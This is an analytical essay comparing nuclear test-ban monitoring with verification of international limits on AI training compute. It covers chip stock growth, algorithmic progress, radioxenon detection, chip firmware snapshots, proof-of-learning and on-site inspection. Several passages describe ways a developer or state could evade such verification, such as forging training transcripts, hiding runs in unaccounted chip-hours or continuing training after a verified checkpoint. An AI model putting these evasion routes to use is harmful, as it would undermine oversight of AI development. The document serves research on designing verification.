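The stock of AI chips is changing too fast for outsiders to treat it as a steady background. If it stayed the same, they might manage even with a poor understanding of it, because they could study it over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of all the AI chips sold to date tripled during 2025, and a headline from November 2026 gives growth of 2.6 times in a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

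Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for the world's stock is 20.2 million leading AI chips. They took it from *AI Chip Owners*, which counts computing capacity in H100-equivalents as well as physical chips, so the unit needs checking. As it happens, the two totals were about the same at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives roughly 20 million physical chips shipped, while its newsletter gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold. If the figure is in H100-equivalents, then at 40 percent utilisation

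20.2 million × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

At that speed, the reference run takes about 12,500 seconds, or three and a half hours. In a year the same chips could complete about 2,500 such runs.

Nobody could join all these chips into one machine, and some of them were not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install and does not subtract those that owners have retired. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and the time they would need to complete the reference run rises to 4.4 hours. The calculation is still a fair measure of how small that run is compared with the total stock. A year-long run on 8,000 chips would use 0.04 percent of the end-2025 stock. A 5 percent error in the estimate of that stock would be about a million chips, 125 times as many as the run needs.

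Each time the stock doubles, the three and a half hours and the run's share of the total both halve. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock doubles in a little under nine months. If earthquakes increased at that rate, the 21 events a day above magnitude 4 would become 55 after one year and about 960 after four. Analysts who could handle only a fixed number of events a day would have to raise their magnitude threshold by about 0.4 every year.

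The comparison overstates the difficulty in one respect. Monitors have to sort sites, and the number of sites may grow more slowly than total capacity because new data centres are larger. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Analysts may find one very large campus easier to deal with than 50 ordinary data centres of the same total size.

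Computing could also become concentrated in fewer companies. Epoch gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Monitors could then account for most of the world's computing by tracking those two companies. But the world total would have grown to 243 times its starting size, so the 20 percent outside those companies would be almost 50 times the original world total.

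Meanwhile, the run itself is getting harder to detect, because leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year. The three-month reference run draws 32 megawatts on H100s. If this rate continued and a developer always used the newest chips, the same run would draw less than 10 megawatts after about three and a half years. Satellites have reliably identified data centres only down to 10 megawatts.

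### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Algorithmic progress is also a problem for a fixed compute threshold, and would be even if the number of chips stopped growing. At Epoch's estimate of threefold progress a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 2.1 years. At sixfold, the top of Epoch's range, the same drop takes 1.3 years.

If an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and never changes that limit, a developer three years from now could stay just below it and produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train today. That is about five times the computation used in the largest run that outsiders have been able to estimate. The developer would be complying with the agreement while building the kind of model it was presumably written to prevent.

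These rates are averages, and particular capabilities may become cheaper at very different speeds. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. That range also reflects cheaper hardware and falling prices, and it concerns inference, so it does not measure progress in training. But it is a reason not to assume that one annual rate will apply to every capability negotiators care about.

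Nuclear testing has no comparable trend. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, so the 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974 still refers to the same size of explosion. Weapon designers have learned to do more without testing, but the yield needed for a useful test does not fall by two-thirds every year.

### Thresholds a thousandfold apart

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared name a compute threshold. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence has the strictest ban, at 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban runs above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set the ban at 10^27 and would require a licence from 10^25. The European and American laws regulate large runs without forbidding them.

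| Compute threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Largest known run, as a multiple | H100s needed for a one-year run | Time on the entire 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 500 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10^25 | Ban in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*; EU law; licence in two proposals | 50 | 800 | 21 minutes |
| 10^26 | California and New York law | 5 | 8,000 | 3.5 hours |
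| 10^27 | Ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 0.5 | 80,000 | 35 hours |

Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run, came out in July 2025, and companies disclose little about their newer models. If frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have passed 10^27 within about five months of Grok 4's release, so the threshold of even the most permissive ban may already be below what developers are training. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26, so the trend does not reliably predict the size of any one company's training runs.

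At the low end, MIRI's draft would monitor training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more. One H100 could do that much computation in under ten months. Monitors could hardly expect to detect such a run from abroad, and the draft relies on registering chips and inspecting the facilities that house them.

### A fixed limit or a falling one

If negotiators fix the threshold at a set number of FLOP, it will permit more capable models every year as algorithms improve. If they lower it to keep covering the same capability, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and training a model to a given capability today takes 8,000 H100s running for a year. In just under two years, 1,000 H100s could do the same training in the same time. After four years it would take about 100, which fit in a 12-metre container.

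Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the level to which the threshold can fall before the policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored places, and finding sites that are already hidden. Finding hidden sites is the first task to fail, and they estimate that it starts to fail below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The year-long reference run is already slightly below that level.

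A search also has to rule out more innocent sites as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These ranges imply that each tenfold reduction in size multiplies the number of data centres by between about 3 and 9. This is the closest computing equivalent to the seismologists' tenfold rule, but it is much less precise. The underlying estimate probably misses some Chinese and company-owned facilities, and was out of date within a year or two. It also leaves out other steady users of electricity, such as the 137 American cryptocurrency mines that US officials had identified, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. A site drawing 100 kilowatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial electricity customers.

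### Thresholds that move

One response is to allow the threshold to be revised. One draft treaty lets its technical secretariat change the thresholds, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its figure as algorithms and hardware improve. This addresses the legal half of the problem, but only if the revisions are quick. If progress is threefold a year, a limit left unchanged for two years ends up nine times too high. An automatic schedule would avoid the delay but might use the wrong rate. If negotiators assumed threefold annual progress and the true rate were sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. Each downward revision, however prompt, also makes violations harder to detect.

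Another option is to tie the limit to what a model can do. *A Narrow Path* does this for changes made after a model's initial training, basing the licence requirement on whether the change increases the model's capabilities rather than on a number of FLOP. A capability limit is closer to the real concern and would not go out of date as algorithms improve. But a verifier has to test the model itself, after the training has happened. Remote monitors would also have nothing to detect, because no sensor outside a data centre can measure a model's capabilities.

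Governments could also define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example as a fifth of the largest known training run. The number of runs above the limit would then stay fairly small, and each would need a large site. This would also focus monitoring on the most advanced models, which pose the least familiar risks, while older capabilities may do less harm once people have had time to prepare. But the limit would rise with the frontier, even as better algorithms let developers train more capable models below it.

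Suppose all three kinds of limit start at 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the largest known run. If algorithms improve threefold and the largest runs grow fivefold each year, the limits will compare as follows after three years.

| Type of limit | Limit after three years (FLOP) | H100s for a one-year run at the limit | Size of run needed today for the same capability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 8,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
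| Falling with algorithmic progress | 3.7 × 10^24 | 300 | 10^26 |
| A fifth of the largest run | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1 million | 3.4 × 10^29 |

Satellites could easily find the sites in the last row, but by then the rule would long since have stopped restricting models as capable as today's best. With the limit rising fivefold and algorithms improving threefold each year, a developer could, after about seven months, match today's largest known run without crossing the limit. A relative limit also requires governments to know the size of the largest run, which companies no longer reliably publish.

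None of these rules both limits a given capability and covers only sites large enough to find from outside. An agreement might do better by slowing the background trends. Two of the eight proposals would cap chip production, which would at least stop the stock from doubling every nine months. Koopmanschap and Barten also raise the possibility of restricting research into better algorithms, but leave open how much that would slow the fall in the computation needed. Such a restriction would need its own verification, and the experiments that improve an algorithm can be far smaller than the training runs that later use it.

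## What remains afterwards, from radioactive gas to a trained model

A government that misses a nuclear test or a training run while it is happening may still find evidence of it later. The last of the seven conditions is that a specific physical trace can remain. Nuclear explosions meet this condition because they create radioactive material that earthquakes and chemical explosives do not. A training run also leaves evidence, above all the trained model, but the people who trained it hold most of that evidence.

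### How xenon escapes and dates an explosion

A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms such as uranium or plutonium into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. The rock around an underground test traps most of these fragments, but xenon is harder to contain because it is a noble gas and reacts with almost nothing. Some may vent through cracks soon after the explosion, and more can seep out over weeks or months as changes in air pressure pump gas through the rock. The National Research Council considers it theoretically possible to detect seepage after more than 300 days. Muffling an explosion in a cavity may weaken the seismic evidence, but the council says it also makes xenon more likely to escape, because the shock heats the surrounding rock less.

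The treaty provides for xenon detectors at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations in the IMS. These detect four isotopes, forms of xenon that decay at different rates. An isotope's half-life is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after one week | Share left after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 1/340,000 | Effectively none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 11 percent | 1/46 million |
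| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 40 percent | 1/1,600 |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | 66 percent | 1/27 |

These shares leave out the xenon that forms later, as other fission products decay.

Because the isotopes decay at different rates, their proportions work as a clock. For xenon-135 and xenon-133,

ratio after t days = starting ratio × 2^(t/5.25 − t/0.38),

so the ratio falls by a factor of about 5.4 every day. Physicists can calculate the starting ratio for any fissile material, and a measured ratio then gives an approximate time for the explosion.

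Civilian nuclear facilities also release radioactive xenon, which makes xenon from a test harder to identify. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption* puts the xenon-133 released by a nuclear power unit at 10^7 to 10^11 becquerels a day (one becquerel is one decay per second). Factories that make medical isotopes can release 10^15 becquerels in a few hours. *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* (Le Petit, Cagniant and colleagues, 2013) assumes a leak one-hundredth that size in its simulation of a release from North Korea's test site.

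The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 can distinguish an underground explosion from a reactor release, since it may be 10,000 times higher after the explosion. But the ratio falls 5.4-fold a day as the isotopes decay, so the difference disappears in about five and a half days. Analysts then have to rely on slower-decaying isotopes, whose ratios are harder to interpret because they depend on the source and on how the gas escaped. Each year the IMS records a few detections in its most suspicious category that come from medical-isotope reactors and other sources unrelated to explosions.

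### North Korea's tests from 2006 to 2016

After North Korea's first test, in 2006, a Swedish xenon detector similar to those in the IMS picked up gas from the explosion. The test was so small that seismic waves alone would have left some doubt about whether it was nuclear.

The second test, in May 2009, produced seismic waves typical of an explosion, but the IMS found no xenon linked to it. Le Petit and colleagues suggest that the rock may have trapped the gas, or that the leak may have been too weak to detect or to distinguish from civilian xenon. They also leave open whether the test was nuclear at all.

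Stations detected radioactive gas seven to eight weeks after the third test, in February 2013. Between 7 and 9 April, a station in Takasaki, Japan, collected three samples with an unusual combination of xenon-133 and xenon-131m. A station in Ussuriysk, Russia, collected two more on 12 and 13 April. Researchers attributed the gas to a nuclear explosion mainly because nothing else in the stations' records resembled it.

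De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), in *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, worked backwards from 57 measurements to estimate where the gas came from, using 51 weather scenarios to account for uncertainty about the winds. The North Korean test site was a likely source, but so was an area near the border between China and Mongolia. Which looked more likely depended on how heavily the researchers weighted faint readings that might have been civilian background. When they set those readings to zero, the likely area shrank towards the test site. Seismologists had already located the explosion there, so identifying the site did not depend on the wind calculations alone.

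The test of January 2016 left weaker evidence. In *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport* (2017), the same team showed that xenon found in Japan seven weeks later could have come from a delayed leak at the test site. But the station had detected only xenon-133, so a civilian source remained possible. More sensitive instruments might help. Le Petit and colleagues tested a French prototype whose minimum detectable amount of xenon-131m was about one-seventieth that of the system it was meant to replace.

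Xenon is therefore specific evidence of fission, but it does not always appear. The National Research Council estimates that at least half of underground tests near one kiloton or larger may release enough xenon to be detected outside the site, even when experienced testers carry them out. If leaks were independent, the chance that three such tests would all release too little xenon to be detected there would be at most one in eight. Tests at the same site by the same team are probably not independent, so the true chance could be higher.

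### What a training run leaves behind

Fission produces radioactive xenon whether or not the tester wants it, and the gas decays at a rate nobody can change. Most evidence of training exists only because someone chose to save it, and although it can last for decades, its owner can delete it in minutes.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Copying and deletion | What it shows about compute, time and place |
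|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Developer | Easy to copy and delete | The size of the model, but not the length, date or place of training |
| Checkpoints | Developer | Easy to copy and delete | The course of the run, if someone can verify the series |
| Training logs, code and data | Developer, sometimes a cloud provider | Easy to copy, delete or alter | All three, if genuine |
| Electricity records | Site operator and utility | Harder to delete, because more than one party has them | Time, place and energy, but compute only roughly |
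| Purchase records | Chip sellers, buyers and banks | Harder to delete, but possible to forge | The most computing the buyer could have done |
| Staff knowledge | Employees and contractors | Impossible to delete, but people may keep quiet | Possibly all three, depending on the person's job |
| The model's behaviour | Anyone who can use it | The developer can withdraw the model, but users may have saved its answers | What the model can do |

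The final weights are the nearest equivalent to nuclear debris, because every successful run produces them. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Estimating training compute requires both the number of weights and the number of training tokens, but the file shows only the number of weights. A trillion-weight model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens used about 10^25 FLOP, and one trained on 17 trillion used about 10^26, but their files are the same size. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) also points out that people could copy an illegal model's weights undetectably, so shutting down the data centre would not get rid of the model.

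Outside parties hold some of the other records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers total each customer's FLOP from allocation logs, bills and usage data, and report the totals to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. This would measure the quantity that a compute threshold limits, but only for customers of providers that cooperate. Electricity records cover more sites in less detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that monitors can convert energy use into approximate FLOP but cannot tell whether the work was AI training, climate simulation or financial modelling. Purchase records show which chips a buyer has but not what it trained on them. They cover much of the market, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that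 owned them.

After a training run, it is harder to hide the people who worked on it than to delete the files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These counts probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could look for AI researchers whose behaviour changes as if they had joined a secret project. But a secret run might involve fewer people than the three model papers list, automation could reduce the number further, and few of those involved would know how many FLOP the run used in total.

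A model's behaviour can reveal that a powerful model exists, if its developer lets outsiders see that behaviour. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). They could do so without the model, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But outsiders learned of the model's ability because OpenAI published the result. The proof doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model, or when and where it was trained.

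### Shavit's plan for creating a record

If training does not reliably leave a trace that outsiders can find, governments could agree to create one. Shavit's 2023 proposal is the most detailed early plan for doing so, and works as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each AI chip.
2. At random moments, firmware (control software built into the chip) pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It calculates a hash of the copy, a short string that practically no other data would produce. It stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it, and the developer keeps the copy.
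3. The developer saves a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, the random numbers used and a series of checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced it. A verifier re-runs a few short segments to see whether training really leads from one checkpoint to the next. This takes place on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier never sees the raw data or weights.
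6. The verifier checks the transcript against the agreement, for example by adding up the compute.

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. Suppose a country has 10 million H100s, and a forbidden run adds 10^26 FLOP to a model in 30 days. At full speed, that takes about 38,600 chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of them will log at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.367 percent chance of containing evidence, and a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip requires

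ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.00367) ≈ 630 inspections

every 30 days, or about 7,600 a year. Stretching the run hardly helps the developer, because inspectors then have more opportunities to choose each chip. Shavit puts the increase in the chance of escaping at less than 5 percent.

This is a detection threshold, which no remote sensor has yet provided for AI training. However, a snapshot taken before a model passes the legal limit does not prove a violation, so the calculation covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Negotiators could compensate by setting the inspectors' target at half the legal limit.

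The threshold also depends on the size of the chip stock. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would need to carry out 232,000 inspections a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By the end of 2025, the actual stock had reached about two-thirds of that capacity. It has been growing roughly 2.6-fold a year, so the number of inspections needed is probably already higher than Shavit estimated.

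The plan covers only the chips that take part. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other scientific computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and the plan relies on inspectors noticing the damage afterwards.

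### How well training transcripts hold up

The most serious gap is in the fifth step, because a transcript is worthless if the developer can forge it. Shavit built on proof of learning, a method for establishing who trained a model, but researchers had already found ways to fool the method's original version. Verifying a treaty is harder, because the developer knows the run's true history and might spend more on a convincing forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

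*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers a partial way to check a developer's account of how a model was trained. A model does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and this advantage gradually fades. A verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that supposedly came just before it. If it shows no such advantage, the developer probably made the checkpoint up. The method also requires the developer to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing any item then scrambles the order, which makes it very hard to invent an innocent training history for a finished model.

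These methods caught the attacks already published against proof of learning, and the new checks added only 1.3 percent to the compute used for training. For the reference run, that would be about 38,000 H100-days, or roughly 100 chips running for a year, plus the compute needed to re-run suspicious segments. The main experiments used a 124-million-weight model trained on 8.8 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or one fifteen-millionth of the reference run. The effect became clearer in somewhat larger models but appeared weaker towards the end of training.

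For a compute limit, the verifier mainly needs to know whether the developer trained on more data than it declared. The test that needs little compute cannot show this, because the verifier can sample only declared data. Re-running a few random segments of the training run would probably expose undeclared training that continued through much of the run, but could miss a modest addition confined to a few segments. That would be a serious flaw in enforcing a rule against particular data, but it matters less for a limit on total FLOP.

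The bigger limitation is that the method does not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. Choi and colleagues can therefore verify only part of a typical frontier run's history. They present their methods as an opening proposal and do not claim provable security.

Other versions take more computation. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), each verifier needed 6.1 percent of the original training time, which for the reference run is equivalent to about 490 H100s for a year. Forgeries succeeded in its tests only when the developer had done part of the training honestly. The design aims to make cheating unprofitable, which would deter a government less than it would deter a company selling computation.

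The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the original training. This requires computing that all parties trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". In 2025, detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run was still an unsolved problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

Newer work tries to make the record less dependent on the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The verifier would still need other methods to establish whether the declared work was legal. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs and hashes records during training, but only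 for simple models that classify images or analyse tables.

All these systems have to be running before the training starts. If nobody hashed a data centre's traffic in March, an inspector who arrives in June cannot recover it. A nuclear test, by contrast, may leave xenon that can still be detected two months later, as happened in 2013, even if the tester kept no records.

### Matching public models to declared runs

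A regulator could also require every model on the market to correspond to a declared training run. A model without a match would be evidence of an undeclared run. This avoids searching for hidden data centres, and there are several ways to match models to runs.

The most direct check is to compare the weights in use with those at the end of a verified run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could issue receipts linking a deployed model to its training, so a regulator would not need to see the weights. Checking declared runs has fairly wide support. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include cryptographic proof of training, re-running declared work, or both.

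A match is harder to establish when the developer controls everything. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that passes verification, secretly continues training and releases the later version. An auditor who has the verified weights could ask both models unusual questions and compare the probabilities they give to possible answers, which tend to differ between models. But some developers add noise or watermarks to their models' answers, which makes the comparison less reliable. If only the developer has the final weights, the auditor can do very little. *ExclaveFL* (2024) concludes that outsiders cannot verify any claim about how a model was trained if they can use it only through an online service.

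Even perfect matching would miss models that developers keep secret. OpenAI's mathematical model was internal when it disproved the conjecture, so a check of public products would have missed it. A government could use a secret model for intelligence or weapons research, and a company could use one to speed up its own AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a secret model's economic, scientific or military effects might become visible only after it had caused harm. They might also be hard to tell from ordinary progress. Shavit recommends that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but acknowledges that this would not prove they had trained nothing else.

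To rule out secret models, a developer would have to account for its chip-hours, including those spent on work with no public result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests using receipts for this, but the receipts would have to cover nearly all chip-hours. If a site with 10,000 H100s accounted for 90 percent of its chip-hours over a year, the remaining 10 percent could still provide about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. That is too little for the reference run but enough to exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The calculation leaves out any chips that the verifier does not know about.

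## Monitoring from outside and verification that needs the host's consent

A foreign government can use training transcripts and chip receipts only if the country hosting the chips agrees to have them made and lets someone else check them. A seismic station in Norway can monitor for Russian tests without Russia's permission. This is the largest practical difference between monitoring a test ban and monitoring a compute threshold, although the line between the two kinds of verification is less clear than this example suggests.

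### Three classes of verification

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Class | Whose cooperation it needs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Little or none from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
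| Access-dependent | The suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | Major chip manufacturers, under an international agreement | Chips that report where they are or that they are doing something forbidden |

Only national technical means count as monitoring from outside. Methods that depend on hardware also need consent, but some of that consent comes from the countries that make the chips, so a country that imports all its chips might have little say in their design.

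Some methods fit more than one class. Energy monitoring, for example, could mean stealing grid data or installing meters, and meters usually need permission. Access may also not be enough. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Without logs, inspectors could count the chips in a building but would struggle to establish how they had been used the month before.

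According to the paper, national technical means would probably detect large installations and unusual flows of hardware or money but be weak against violations that happen in software. A forbidden training run at a known data centre is one such violation.

### Consent in test-ban monitoring

Test-ban monitoring also depends on consent. Governments host the IMS stations on their territory and could stop sending the data. Baker notes that if the comprehensive test ban entered into force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's executive council would have to approve an on-site inspection.

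The clearest case is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The American team buried a cable close to the device. The advancing shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses measured how fast it shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave, from which the team could calculate the yield without relying on distant seismometers. Comparing that yield with the magnitude recorded abroad tested the correction for local rock that seismologists use in their yield estimates.

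Outsiders could make this measurement only by invitation, but the result remained useful after they left because the rock under a test site stays the same. The findings from a comparable visit to a data centre would go out of date when new chips arrived or the software changed.

Seismic monitoring can also detect smaller explosions if the host allows instruments at its test site, where the detection threshold is 5 tons. If the host expelled them, the threshold would rise to 20 tons with regional stations or 200 tons with distant ones. The host could also switch off its own IMS stations, but the waves would still reach stations abroad.

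### Promises not to interfere

It is easier to hide from a satellite than from a seismometer, since a roof is enough to block the view. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore promised in several treaties not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and in some cases not to conceal what the other side needed to see.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, counts ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in Uppsala University's data on 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, all in treaties between two states. The count must depend on how the database classifies clauses, because Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also prohibits its many parties from interfering with national technical means. Still, the pattern suggests that an AI agreement with many members would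 have few precedents to follow.

A ban on concealment would also be harder to write for AI than for missiles. A missile under a tarpaulin is fairly obviously hidden, but a data centre has a roof anyway. It may also have batteries that smooth its power draw because the utility required them. Negotiators would have to decide which ordinary engineering choices counted as concealment.

### What a host would have to allow

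*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out what a verifier could do with the host's cooperation. The main elements fit together as follows:

1. Companies declare their large clusters and what each one has been used for, including the models, data and code involved.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that the chips are there.
3. Network taps, devices that both sides have examined, copy a random sample of the data passing between chips.
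4. Sensors beside the chips record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals.
5. The verifier recomputes random samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.

Declarations alone would not be enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting by developers is no replacement for external oversight.

The recomputation runs on a small trusted cluster, as in Shavit's plan. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it knows that the tests haven't been tampered with. The host controls everything that leaves the room, including staff, storage devices and radio signals, so that little more than a verdict can get out after the model weights are brought in.

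A simple calculation shows how much such access could achieve. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s running all year at 40 percent utilisation, and its operator declares that all of them are serving customers. Hiding the reference run there would take 8,000 of the chips, so 8 percent of the declared work would be false. If the verifier recomputes n samples chosen at random and always recognises a false one,

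chance of detection = 1 − 0.92^n,

which reaches 90 percent at 28 samples. At a site with a million chips, the false share would fall to 0.8 percent and the verifier would need 287 samples.

Like Shavit's random inspections, these checks would have a true detection threshold, but only if the verifier could recognise forged results. The calculation also assumes that the operator declares all its chips busy. If it falsely declared 8,000 of them idle, recomputation would not reveal this, and the verifier would need the power sensors to detect it.

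### Six layers with one weak point

The same report groups the possible methods into six layers. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that several together provide redundancy. Whether a layer would keep working after a host's withdrawal is inferred from how it operates.

| Layer | What it would supply | Could it continue if the host withdrew? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | No, because the verifier could no longer inspect the chips or be sure of receiving the records |
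| Network taps | Samples of traffic between chips | No |
| Sensors, with recomputation | Evidence that declared work accounts for the chips' activity | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Partly, if staff can still reach the verifier safely |
| Interviews | Accounts that inspectors can compare | No |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | Yes |

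Satellite imagery is the kind of monitoring that most resembles a seismic network, but the report treats it only as a supplement to the six, because it is less robust.

Every layer has to cover four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, checking that it followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work on known clusters, and ruling out hidden clusters. A government that wants to cheat will look for the task that verifiers do worst. Suppose verifiers had a 90 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site. A government with enough untracked chips would choose the hidden site, and better sensors at declared sites would not improve the chance of catching it.

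The layers also need very different amounts of preparation. The three that rely on people could give some assurance fairly soon, though nobody knows how much, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps need software that can tell from traffic whether a cluster ran only what its owner declared. Sensors need tamper-proof enclosures and better models of how much power each kind of work should use. Experiments in 2026 distinguished training from inference accurately on small numbers of chips, but were less accurate when the work was disguised in unfamiliar ways.

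Security features built into chips may take the longest, because fixing a design flaw can mean replacing the hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's chip security technologies. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Wasil and colleagues thought in 2024 that some hardware mechanisms could be ready quickly, while others might need several years of research.

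According to Daley, seismologists in an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the comprehensive test ban's verification system. Daley thinks AI verification is needed sooner than that and proposes short, repeated trials.

American and Chinese researchers, among others, have begun to work together on verification on a small scale. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and considers how the two countries might conduct research on verification that both trust. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more testing, so the joint effort is closer to the start of the seismologists' two decades of work than to the end.

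### Why states refuse to be inspected

Persuading a government to let verifiers in may be harder than solving the technical problems. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side, but not so much that it gives that side a military advantage, and that these two requirements often conflict.

They express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount for future periods, a deal can hold if

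[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves both sides by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

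Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The temptation is then 5, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 44 percent. If satellites and spies provide 20 percent, the two sides need inspections. If G doubles to 120, the temptation rises to 11, and the deal fails even if monitors detect every unsuccessful attempt, because the gain from successful attempts is too large. A gain that large is a serious possibility for AI if, as some people expect, a lead at the frontier could become permanent.

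The model also assumes that when secret arming succeeds, everyone learns of it immediately. A state with a new weapon usually wants its rivals to know, but a government might prefer to use a secret AI model quietly. Punishment would then depend more heavily on monitoring, and the required τ would be higher.

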